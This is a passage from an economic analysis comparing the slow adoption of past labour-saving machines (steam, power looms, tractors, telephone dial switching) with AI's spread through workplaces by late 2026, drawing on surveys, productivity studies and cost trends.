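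The table ranks the causes by how consistently they appear across the cases and how good the evidence is. The last column gives a rough judgment of the longest delay each cause can plausibly explain.

| Cause | Where it mattered | Where it mattered little | Longest plausible delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immature machines | Steam, power looms, tractors in corn country, cotton pickers | Threshing after 1786; containers | About 100 years (cotton picker) |
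| Low wages | Ulster linen, threshing in southern England, tractors in the early 1930s | Cotton spinning | About 35 years (southern threshing, 1815–50) |
| Running cost | Steam far from coal mines; factory electricity | Cotton picking in the Delta states | About 20 years (electricity, 1895–1917) |
| Complementary change | Factories with a motor on each machine; containers; cotton in the Delta states | Threshing | 10–20 years (separate motors) |
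| Existing equipment | Waterwheels, factory steam engines, farm horses | Hand spinning and cotton picking | 10–20 years (farm horses) |
| Law and resistance | Threshing after 1830; some ports | Power looms, traction engines, most container routes | About 5 years (threshing) |

The top three causes are hard to separate, because they all affect whether a machine saves money. An inefficient steam engine was both immature and expensive to run. Wages determine how good a machine has to be before anyone will buy it. If weavers had earned only a laborer's wage, Allen's calculations imply that the power loom would not have paid until around 1820, more than fifteen years later than it did.

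Stokey's summary of Mansfield's research supports putting these causes first. After adjusting for differences between industries, an innovation's profitability and its cost relative to a firm's assets explained the speed of adoption very well. For hybrid corn, the main factors were how much better the new seed was and how much corn each farm grew.

Costs do not explain every delay. Even after the new method could save money for at least some users, organizational and technical obstacles may have delayed adoption by roughly seven years for container ships and nearly twenty for Delta cotton and separate factory motors.

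Existing equipment delayed replacement most when a machine replaced another machine or an animal, such as a waterwheel or a farm horse. An employer who replaced hired workers usually had no earlier investment to lose. Handloom weavers, for example, worked at home, so a manufacturer could stop sending them yarn without scrapping a mill. Investment in old equipment is therefore a better explanation for why steam engines and horses lasted than for why hand labor did.

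Resistance ranks last because it rarely delayed a machine for more than a few years. Laws had larger effects, mainly by changing the supply or cost of labor. England's old Poor Law slowed the spread of the threshing machine, while the end of the bracero program sped up the adoption of the tomato harvester. Laws aimed directly at machines, such as the red flag rule for traction engines, mattered less.

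### Limits of the comparison

Nine cases are too few to test these causes statistically, and nearly all the evidence is British or American. Wages were high in both countries by the standards of the time, which probably made machines worthwhile earlier than elsewhere. Other countries could also end up using less of a technology. Grübler reports that the United States began adopting cars rapidly around 1910 and reached almost 600 per thousand people, while Japan began in the 1950s and had about 300 per thousand in the 1990s.

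These cases also include only machines that eventually replaced muscle power, which makes replacement look more certain than it was. Grübler notes that most inventions never spread. In the nineteenth century, for instance, Americans registered more than a thousand patents for devices to stop wood-burning locomotives from throwing out sparks that started fires. None solved the problem, which ended only when railroads replaced steam with diesel and electric locomotives.

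The choice of cases may also make replacement look slower than it usually was. Economists have written a lot about steam, factory motors and tractors, partly because their slow spread was a puzzle. They have written less about equipment that most firms bought within eight years, like some of the innovations Mansfield studied.

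## What AI has taken over at work by late 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Four years later, about a quarter of American firms and nearly half of American workers were using AI on the job. Workers estimated that it helped with about 6 percent of their working hours and saved them about 2 percent of all working hours. AI has gone furthest in software, where it writes most of the code at some companies, but people still direct and check much of that work. There is no clear sign that AI has reduced total employment, though employers may be hiring fewer young people in the jobs it can do best.

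### How many firms and workers use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of firms whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 25.0 percent on November 1, 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which reprints the bureau's series.

Earlier figures are not comparable because the Bureau has changed the survey question. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that use grew from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025, while the survey asked only about AI used to produce goods or services. The Bureau then asked about any business function, and measured use rose to about 18 percent. In October 2026 it changed the wording to "Super Intelligence or SI" because an executive order had renamed the technology, as Willison (2026) describes in *The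 U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The new name seems to have had little effect on the results, which were 24.6 percent just before the change and 24.2 percent just after.

Other surveys give much higher figures. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census survey with one by the consultancy McKinsey and with payment records from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) adds an Atlanta Fed survey of executives. The worker figures come from *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) and *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* (Tom's Hardware), which reports a Gallup poll.

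| Survey | What it counts | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US firms that used AI in the past two weeks | November 2026 | 25% |
| Ramp | Its business customers that paid for AI that month | September 2026 | 56% |
| Atlanta Fed | Workers at firms whose executives report using AI | November 2025 | 78% |
| McKinsey | Respondents in 97 countries whose organizations use AI | May–June 2026 | Nearly 90% |
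| Real-Time Population Survey | US workers who use generative AI for their jobs | May 2026 | 45% |
| Gallup | US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | February 2026 | 50% |

Large firms are more likely to use AI than small ones. By October 2026, 41 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with 21 to 24 percent of those with fewer than 50. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up about 95 percent of American firms but employ only 27 percent of workers. Allen thinks the biggest reason for the gap between surveys is probably that they sample different groups.

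But firm size explains less than a quarter of the 60-point gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that weighting firms by employment raises the share using AI from 18 to 32 percent. The Atlanta Fed's survey, also weighted by employment, found 78 percent at about the same time. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in who answers and what they count as use. Allen notes that about a tenth of Census respondents did not know whether their firm used AI, and that executives may feel pressure to say it does.

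The number of users is also a poor measure of how much work AI does. In the Real-Time Population Survey, workers also answer questions about hours. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, the share of workers who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of working hours in which people used AI rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent, and the time they said it saved rose from 1.6 to 2.2 percent of working hours.

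In a 40-hour week, 6.3 percent is about two and a half hours for the average worker, or about six and a half for each person who used AI that week. Those users saved a little over two hours each. *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (Stepler, 2026) reports broadly similar results from a Census survey of households, in which about a third of recent users said they had finished tasks one to two hours faster.

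Heavy use has grown faster than the number of users. Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that the share of adults who used AI at least six days a week rose from 8 percent in March 2026 to 19 percent in August. These figures include use at home, so we can't tell how much of the increase was at work.

### Which tasks AI does

Most workers use AI for part of a task. Epoch AI, a research group, asked workers about ten kinds of task. Among those who did each kind, the share using AI ranged from 25 percent for record-keeping to 57 percent for designing systems and software. AI rarely did most or all of a task. When it did, workers reported saving time on 53 percent of tasks, compared with 37 percent when it only assisted.

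One in five workers said AI now did at least one task that they had previously given to a coworker or contractor. This is direct evidence that AI has displaced people from some tasks, but it does not show whether the coworker lost any paid hours. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which frequent AI users said they spent less time searching and writing, while most reported no change in collaboration or mental effort.

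AI developers have automated much more of their own programming. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. The same month, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*.

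These figures are compatible because they measure different things. Anthropic counted how much of the code AI wrote, while Google DeepMind counted how often a change still needed a person. Similarly, the power looms at Lowell wove all the cloth but still needed weavers to tend them.

Even organizations that work on AI vary a good deal in how they use it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 of them. By mid-2026, 17 percent of their pull requests (proposed changes to a program) contained signs that AI had written some of the code. That figure is a minimum, because programmers can use AI without leaving a trace. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests without such signs. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with them.

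### From more code to more software

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests completed per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not reach its goal until the tenth month, when it labeled about 90 percent of its pull requests as written by AI.

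Developers who took up AI early were already more productive than their colleagues, so a comparison between users and non-users would exaggerate its effect. The researchers instead compared each developer with their own earlier record:

log(pull requests) = developer effect + β × (used AI that month) + δ × (after June 2025) + error

The developer effect accounts for lasting differences between people, and δ for any general change after the company set its goal. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and kept rising with practice. In a version that also removes changes shared by everyone in a given month, the gain reached about 50 percent. So AI may not account for the whole doubling, although removing shared changes could hide some of its effect.

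Developers gained more with experience, as the weavers at Lowell did when they learned to run more looms. The gains were also larger in programs started since 2022 and barely appeared in old ones, much as separate motors worked best in new factories.

The share of changes the company had to undo did not rise, so there is no sign that quality collapsed. But each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. The company also gave its developers unlimited access to AI tools, and according to He and colleagues, its gains are closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

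A pull request is only a step toward finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, through to the release of finished software. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from those that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

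| Measure of output | Level after adopting AI (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to people's work at later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. For a single stage in which the two matter equally, output is

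output = [½ × A^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3)]^(−1/3)

where A is the work AI helps to produce and H is the human effort, both set to 1 at the start. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises by only 24 percent. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by no more than 26 percent. (The equal weights are hypothetical.) By contrast, Manuelli and Seshadri's elasticity between tractors and horses was about 5.5, because a tractor could do a horse's work. AI will have a much larger effect on finished software if it can also take over the review.

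The count of releases may understate the gain, because a release with fifty new features counts the same as one that fixes a typo. The study also misses much of the software that companies write for their own use. But while the number of new apps rose in three of the four marketplaces the researchers studied, customers' total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them.

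The doubling of pull requests in the study by He and colleagues is therefore consistent with the much smaller rise in releases found by Demirer and colleagues, who also found a large increase in pull requests. Because the first study stops at the pull request, we can't tell from it whether the company's customers received twice as much useful software.

### Young workers and total employment

The best-known evidence that AI has reduced hiring comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), which uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. The paper ranks occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do and tracks employment by age. The November 2025 update found that, since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen 16 percent in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed. The first version, published that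 August, had found 13 percent. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline.

The researchers compared jobs within the same firm in the same month, so a general hiring freeze can't explain the result. But something other than AI could have reduced demand for young programmers in particular. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. The decline remained when the researchers left out technology firms, so these factors are less likely to explain all of it. The link to AI is still indirect, because the researchers measured whether AI could do a job's tasks, not whether the employer used it.

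In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, including programming and customer support, about their chatbot use. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared changes in both between chatbot users and non-users, and made similar comparisons between workplaces. They found no significant effect on pay or hours, and their margin of error excluded average effects larger than 1 percent.

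Both studies could be right. Humlum and Vestergaard mostly observed people who already had jobs, while a cut in entry-level hiring affects people who are not hired. Their data also end in 2024, before agents that could write whole programs were common. But if AI were the main reason for the American decline, we would expect at least some effect among the people and workplaces using it most. The payroll study is good evidence that young people's prospects worsened in exposed jobs, but only moderate evidence that AI was the cause.

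Evidence on programmers as a group points more to slower growth than to job losses. Research by Crane and Soto, cited by Baily, Byrne and colleagues in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, found that growth in demand for coders slowed noticeably after ChatGPT's release.

Employers report that AI has had almost no effect on the size of their total workforce. When the Census Bureau asked firms in the winter of 2025–26 how AI had changed their employment over the previous six months, 2.3 percent reported an increase, 2.0 percent a decrease and 95.7 percent no change. The answers differed little by firm size. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports similar answers from executives in four countries, about nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected employment at their firms over the past three years. Such surveys are more likely to pick up a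 large layoff than a decision not to replace a junior employee who leaves, so they don't contradict the payroll evidence. But given their results, a large fall in total employment before early 2026 is very unlikely.

### Productivity

*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) cites early studies in which AI made call center workers 14 percent more productive and programmers 56 percent faster. The best starting point for estimating the gain across the whole economy is the time workers say they save. If they had spent all of it producing at their usual rate, output per hour in mid-2026 would have been about 2.2 percent higher than without AI. The increase in this gain since late 2024 would have added 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Crafts estimates that steam added at most 0.41 points a year to British growth, and that it took until eighty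 years after Watt's patent to reach that rate.

The actual gain from AI was probably smaller. Workers may spend some of the saved time on breaks, and they can misjudge how much time they save. In a 2025 trial by the evaluator METR, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with the AI tools of the time but believed the tools had made them faster. Yotzov and colleagues found that about nine in ten executives saw no effect on productivity at their firms.

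Official statistics are too erratic to settle the question. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimates, output per hour in American business fell in the first quarter of 2025, then grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter. Swings that large would hide a contribution from AI of a few tenths of a percentage point.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". He estimates that building data centers had raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the effects of the stock market boom. This increase in GDP comes from spending on AI and higher share prices, so it would appear even if AI had not yet made any worker more productive.

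### AI on the four dates

The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, dates from 2017, five years before ChatGPT. That gap between invention and commercial use is much shorter than the fifteen to forty years Grübler found typical. The gap is about seventy years if counted from the first AI research programs of the 1950s.

AI is far from doing half of all mental work. The closest equivalent to the share of cloth woven on power looms is the share of working hours that AI saves, which was about 2 percent in mid-2026. At some companies, though, AI now writes more than half of the code. The company that He and colleagues studied reached that point between mid-2025 and April 2026, about three years after ChatGPT's release. The power loom took about thirty years to do half of Britain's cotton weaving.

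Overall employment has not yet fallen, but it has declined among young workers in jobs exposed to AI. If AI caused that decline, some occupations have started to lose entry-level positions to AI while it still does a small share of the economy's work.

Few earlier machines had spread as far as AI after four years. Electric motors supplied only 0.3 percent of American factory power six years after manufacturers first used them. Mechanical cotton pickers spread faster, harvesting 8 percent of the American crop after two years, though they had taken almost a century to develop.

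We can also estimate a 10–90 lag by drawing a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent through the first and last figures in each series.

| Measure of AI use in the US | Earlier | Later | Implied 10–90 lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 17.3% (November 2025) | 24.6% (October 2026) | 9 years |
| Working hours assisted by AI | 4.1% (late 2024) | 6.3% (mid-2026) | 15–17 years |
| Working hours saved by AI | 1.6% (late 2024) | 2.2% (mid-2026) | 20–24 years |

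The lag more than doubles when we measure hours saved instead of firms. These are rough measures of speed so far, because each depends on only two survey results, and the data on hours end in spring 2026, before most of the jump in near-daily use that Edelman reports.

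## Whether the old delays apply to AI

Most of the earlier machines spread slowly because they worked badly at first or cost too much to run. AI is getting better and cheaper much faster than they did, so those delays should be shorter. But companies still have to reorganize work around AI, and somebody still has to check the results and take responsibility for them. How long the change takes depends heavily on how much of this work AI can do itself.

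### What AI costs

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

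American steam power took about 70 years to become 80 percent cheaper. By Crafts's figures, British steam power took 80 years, from 1830 to 1910. At 13-fold a year, the same fall takes

ln 5 / ln 13 ≈ 0.63 years,

or between seven and eight months.

How fast the price falls depends on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year and cites earlier research that found about 25-fold on one mathematics test and 3-fold on another. Roodman and Bye also find that the decline slows, from 75-fold a year when AI first reaches a given score to 4.7-fold two years later. Investors may also be subsidizing prices, since many AI companies lose money. But even at 3-fold a year, an 80 percent fall would take less than a year and a half.

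Low wages delayed the adoption of several of the old machines. Ulster's linen weavers kept their work for years by accepting very low pay. A worker who competed with AI on price alone would need a 92 percent pay cut every year to match a 13-fold annual fall in its price.

But the price of a test answer is only part of the cost of finished work. Suppose a person charges $100 to write a report. An AI system drafts it for $10, and someone then spends $30 worth of time checking and correcting the draft. If AI becomes 13 times cheaper, the total falls from $40 to about $31, and further price cuts could save less than $1. A draft that needs less checking would save more. For short office tasks, the price of AI is probably no longer the main obstacle, though running an AI agent for hours on a long task can still be expensive.

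### Chips, power and old equipment

Most people who could use AI at work already have a computer and an internet connection. An employer can pay for AI by the month, so a small firm doesn't face the large fixed cost that kept small workshops from buying steam engines. Small firms still use AI less than large ones, which suggests they face other obstacles, such as the time it takes to find out what AI is good for.

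AI's heavy equipment is in data centers, which take much longer to build than software takes to install. The largest are approaching a gigawatt of power capacity, enough for about a million American homes, according to Epoch AI. A shortage of chips or electricity could therefore slow the spread of AI even if every employer wanted it.

So far, capacity has grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of the group's reports, puts the growth in capacity to run AI agents at 4.6-fold in a year. In mid-2026 AI saved about 2.2 percent of American working hours, by workers' own estimates. To save half of them, it would have to do about 23 times as much. At 4.6-fold a year, capacity would grow that much in

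ln 23 / ln 4.6 ≈ 2.1 years.

This assumes that construction keeps up and that each hour saved takes as much computing as it does now. Harder work will probably take more computing, and some of the new capacity will go to other uses. Stewart's (2026) upper estimate in *The Epoch Brief* is that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist, but only if they run on cheap models. Investors could also stop building if demand disappoints them. Baily and colleagues warn that investment in data centers and power generation is hard to reverse, and that earlier building booms based on wrong forecasts did substantial damage. The need to build equipment could plausibly delay AI by several years, but a delay of decades would require the building boom to collapse.

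Old equipment should delay AI less than it delayed steam engines and tractors. A farmer who bought a tractor already owned horses, but an employer who uses AI instead of hiring someone has little to scrap. The main exception is old software, since He and colleagues found that programmers gained little from AI when working on older programs.

### General but unreliable

Early tractors could plow wheat fields but could not weed between rows of corn, so corn farmers waited years for a better design. AI is much more general. The same model can write a letter, correct a program and summarize a contract. Improvements also reach users faster, because a company can give all its customers a new model on the same day, while a farmer had to buy a new tractor.

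However, a system that can attempt almost any office task may still fail too often for anyone to rely on it. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that led its performance index, on real tasks from its staff's work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

Small error rates add up over a long task. If a task has 20 steps and AI gets each one right 98 percent of the time, it gets all 20 right only

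0.98^20 ≈ 67 percent

of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it succeeds 98 percent of the time. (This assumes that errors are independent and that AI never catches its own.) The arithmetic supports both sides. It explains why a model that does well on short tests can disappoint at work, and also why a modest improvement in reliability could suddenly make whole jobs possible to automate.

Much work is also physical. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, Kishtainy (2025) cites the economist William Nordhaus's tests for whether an economy is approaching unlimited growth in productivity. Most of the tests are far from being met, because so much of the economy consists of work like cutting hair and looking after small children. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI also expects the physical parts of scientific research to advance proportionally less than the digital parts by 2030. The need for physical work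 limits the share of all work that AI can do without capable robots, but it does little to slow AI in offices.

### Licenses and liability

In many professions, the law lets only a licensed person do certain tasks. In October 2026 Utah began a trial that lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. A doctor must approve each of the first 100 prescriptions in advance and review the next 400 afterwards. After that, doctors check a weekly sample. Utah had already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications.

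A popular service could get through 500 prescriptions quickly, so these steps need not cause much delay. Permission for other conditions, riskier drugs and other states may take much longer. Utah's trial is evidence that a government can relax a licensing rule once a system exists, but acne is an easy place to start because a mistake is seldom dangerous.

Liability is harder to settle by testing the system. When a doctor or engineer makes a serious mistake, the injured person knows whom to sue, but if an AI system makes it, the blame could fall on the developer, the employer or whoever approved the result. Many employers will want a person to sign off on the work even when AI does nearly all of it. Parliament's requirement that a person walk ahead of every traction engine similarly kept people involved in work the engine could do without them.

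None of the laws aimed directly at the earlier machines seems to have delayed them by much more than five years. Licensing could cause longer delays in medicine, law and other fields where the task itself requires a license. Employers usually don't need permission to use AI for programming or marketing.

### Union contracts

Some unions have already bargained over AI and automation. The dockworkers' contract that followed the 2024 strike bans fully automated terminals until 2030. The Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract with Hollywood studios, reached after a strike of nearly five months, bars studios from counting AI's output as a writer's work or making a writer use AI. A writer may use it with the studio's consent.

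These contracts control how employers use machines more than whether they use them, and this has precedents. *The Past and Future of Work* (Schneider and Vipond, 2023) cites research arguing that machine-breakers in the industrial revolution mainly wanted to steer employers away from machines that reduced skill and required factory discipline.

Few workers have the bargaining power of writers or dockworkers. Only about 6 percent of American private-sector workers belonged to a union in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Programmers and office workers also can't stop shipments by striking, as dockworkers can. Professional groups and voters could have more influence by persuading legislators to keep or tighten licensing rules. Resistance is unlikely to delay AI for long in most offices unless it changes the law.

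### How AT&T replaced its operators

The slow replacement of telephone operators may be the closest precedent for automating office work. AT&T provided most of America's telephone service for most of the twentieth century. In 1920, operators made up 65 percent of telephone workers. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, ask why AT&T took so long to replace them even though it had plenty of money, made its own equipment and knew a lot about automatic switches.

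When a customer picked up the telephone, a light on the switchboard alerted an operator, who asked for the number. She often passed the call to a second operator, who completed the connection. The first operator also timed the call and wrote the billing ticket. At busy times she might handle 200 to 300 calls an hour.

Almon Strowger invented a mechanical telephone switch in 1889. Some small independent companies adopted it, especially where they could not staff a switchboard all night. AT&T tested automatic switches in the early 1900s and concluded that they saved little money and did not improve service. The switches did not match operators' speed and accuracy until about 1917. AT&T's engineers then expected them to cut the number of operators needed by 70 to 80 percent.

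The growth of AT&T's telephone network had made operators increasingly expensive. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, so one with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion. In large cities, each new subscriber made the operators' work more complicated, and AT&T's need for operators grew faster than its network. According to a 1930 account, the company would soon have needed most of the young women in American cities.

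But AT&T had built almost everything else in its business around operators. Customers needed telephones with dials, new numbers and new directories, and they had to learn to dial. In large cities, callers asked for an exchange by name, and they could not dial a name until AT&T put letters beside the numbers. Local offices needed new wiring, sometimes new buildings, and new ways to handle billing and emergency calls. Regulators had to approve any change in prices.

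Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to explain why such connections discourage automation. Each activity, such as billing, involves a task of its own and also depends on switching. The cost of an activity is

cost = 1 − ½α × (tasks automated: 0, 1 or 2) − β × (1 if both tasks use the same method, 0 if not)

where ½α is the saving from automating one task, and β is the benefit of having the two tasks fit together. Suppose α is 0.2 and β is 0.15. The activity costs 0.85 when people do both tasks. Automating only the switching raises this to 0.90, because the saving of 0.10 is smaller than the 0.15 lost when the tasks no longer fit together. Automating both lowers the cost to 0.65, but the company then has to pay for changing every activity as well as the switching.

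AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Dial service covered 32 percent of its system by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. The last switchboard with local operators closed in 1978 on Santa Catalina Island, California, where about 2,000 people lived. Large cities changed first because that was where automatic switches saved the most.

| City's rank by size in 1910 | At least partly on dial by 1940 |
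|---|---|
| 1–50 | 98% |
| 51–100 | 79% |
| 101–500 | 31% |
| All others | 7% |

Feigenbaum and Gross searched more than 26,000 newspaper pages for the dates when towns switched to dial service, then compared telephone employment before and after. In cities of up to 100,000 people, the number of operators fell by nearly half and total telephone employment by about 30 percent. The companies hired more clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers, which is good evidence that they reorganized the work as well as replacing the switchboards.

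AT&T had changed about half of its system by around 1936, 17 years after Norfolk. The delay comes to ninety years only when counted from Strowger's invention to the last small island. The thirty years before Norfolk had two causes that are hard to separate: the need to reorganize, which Feigenbaum and Gross emphasize, and the quality of the early switches, which by their own account AT&T did not consider good enough. American regulation was probably not the main reason for the long final stage, since the change also took decades in Britain and Australia, where state postal services ran the telephones. Both countries opened their first automatic exchanges in 1912, but Britain closed its last manual one in 1976 and Australia in 1991.

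Tasks are connected in the same way at the companies now adopting AI. Faster programming, for instance, is of limited use until someone reviews and releases the code. But Strowger's switch could only connect calls, so customers had to learn to dial. An AI system that understands speech could answer as an operator did, connect the call, write the bill and help someone who had the wrong number. It might therefore replace the operator while the rest of the business stayed much the same. It could also serve a tiny exchange without expensive equipment there. If AI becomes reliable enough to take over a whole job, AT&T's experience will be a much weaker guide to how long the change takes.

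Feigenbaum and Gross's *Answering the Call of Automation* finds that the change to dial telephones did not reduce employment among later groups of young women, because clerical and service jobs grew. But women who were operators when their city changed to dial were more likely, ten years later, to be in lower-paid occupations or no longer working.

### Why productivity may rise late

Reorganization can also keep a new technology's benefits from showing up in the statistics. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue that companies spend heavily on new methods and training that national accounts mostly do not count as investment. Measured productivity therefore looks too low at first and too high later, which gives the curve its J shape.

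Suppose 100 employees produce goods worth $10 million a year. For one year, 10 of them stop producing goods and redesign the company's work around AI. Output falls to $9 million, so productivity appears to fall by 10 percent, because output doesn't include the value of the redesign. The next year all 100 produce goods again, and output reaches $11.5 million. Productivity appears to rise by 28 percent, but the new methods are 15 percent more productive than the old ones.

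The J-curve is a good reason not to treat weak productivity figures as proof that AI has failed. But it can't show that AI will succeed, because a company that wastes its money on a bad redesign looks the same in the first year as one whose redesign later succeeds. Baily and colleagues cite a 2025 McKinsey survey in which 80 percent of companies using generative AI saw no tangible effect on their overall earnings. We would expect that result either early in a J-curve or if the technology were a disappointment.

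How long any gains last depends on what kind of invention AI is. Baily and colleagues compare three kinds. The light bulb made work safer and helped workers see, but it added nothing more to growth once every workplace had one. The electric dynamo, a generator, raised productivity for longer because it led to new products and new kinds of factory. The microscope improved research by helping people make other discoveries.

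If AI were like the light bulb and raised output per hour by 10 percent over 20 years, it would add about half a percentage point a year to growth and then stop. If it were like the microscope, it could keep growth higher for much longer. Baily and colleagues think generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope.

The evidence offered for comparing AI to the microscope, as a tool that speeds up research, is fairly indirect. AI-related patents rose by about 50 percent, but most of that increase came before ChatGPT, and a patent on AI is not evidence that AI helped to invent anything. About 60 public companies a quarter began to mention AI in connection with research in 2023, but this measures what executives talk about more than research results. The comparison is still useful because a tool that speeds up research could also speed up its own improvement, which neither the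 light bulb nor the dynamo could do much.

### The case for decades

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades. They treat inventing better models, developing useful products and adopting those products as separate stages. Better models can arrive quickly, but people and institutions change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

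Steam and electricity took a long time to have their largest effects, which supports this view, and computing was slow too. According to Baily and colleagues, engineers had the transistor and the basic principles of computer design by the end of the 1940s, but information technology did not cause a surge in productivity until some fifty years later.

Electricity took about 40 years after Edison's light bulb to supply half of factory power. Forked Lightning's *To predict the future of work with AI, study the past* suggests that AI adoption will take another four decades if the breakthroughs of 2014–17 were as important as Edison's first power station.

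That estimate relies too heavily on one comparison. The same article reports that only 3 percent of American homes had electric light in 1899, nearly two decades after Edison's patent, while almost half of American workers used AI on the job within four years of ChatGPT's release. Counting users overstates how much work AI does. But with so many workers already using it, most employers will not face the decades-long wait for access that many manufacturers faced for cheap electricity.

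Kishtainy expects AI to need new ways of organizing work, as steam and electricity did, but points out that computing took less time to raise productivity than steam did. On that basis, AI should take even less time, though it may not bring the spectacular growth that enthusiasts predict.

### The case for a much faster change

People who expect a faster change often argue that steam engines and electric motors are the wrong comparison for AI. An educated immigrant can start work in a new country within months, sometimes weeks. Nobody has to redesign the economy first, because the immigrant can ask questions, learn local methods and look for useful work. If AI became as capable and independent as that immigrant, companies could take it on in much the same way.

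Economies have absorbed new workers quickly before. In the decade before 1914, about a million immigrants a year arrived in the United States, mostly from Europe, and many found work in factories. But immigrants face licensing rules, employers who doubt their qualifications, and work that depends on knowing people. The comparison with AI also holds only if AI can do a whole job with little supervision. The models Epoch AI tested in November 2026 could not yet do this to its standard.

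A second argument is that AI can do much of the work needed to adopt it. In every earlier case, people had to improve the machine and fit it into the workplace. Suppose a company needs 100,000 hours of engineering to reorganize around AI. Ten engineers working 2,000 hours a year would take five years. If AI did 90 percent of the work, the same ten could finish the rest in six months.

Some parts of a reorganization would speed up less. Managers would still have to agree on what they want, customers would have to accept it, and regulators might have to approve it. AI could have helped AT&T design a new numbering system, but millions of people would still have had to learn to dial. The time saved therefore depends on how much of the delay is technical work rather than waiting for other people.

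In the most dramatic version of the case for speed, AI helps to build better AI, which then improves itself even faster. AI already writes most of the code at some leading developers. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its performance index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, appeared. Non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points a year. The rise since September 2024 has been steady rather than accelerating, but progress in what AI can do could still be speeding up, because a point near the top of the scale may represent a much larger improvement than a point near the bottom.

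People who think the old delays will apply to AI and people who don't can each choose a precedent that supports their view. Schneider and Vipond argue that a useful precedent has to match the scale of the change. They think the best match for AI may be the first industrial revolution, because its machines replaced human strength and dexterity on a large scale, while the computers of recent decades mostly helped people do their jobs. They add that an economist in 1750, even with excellent data on the recent past, could not have predicted the next hundred years.

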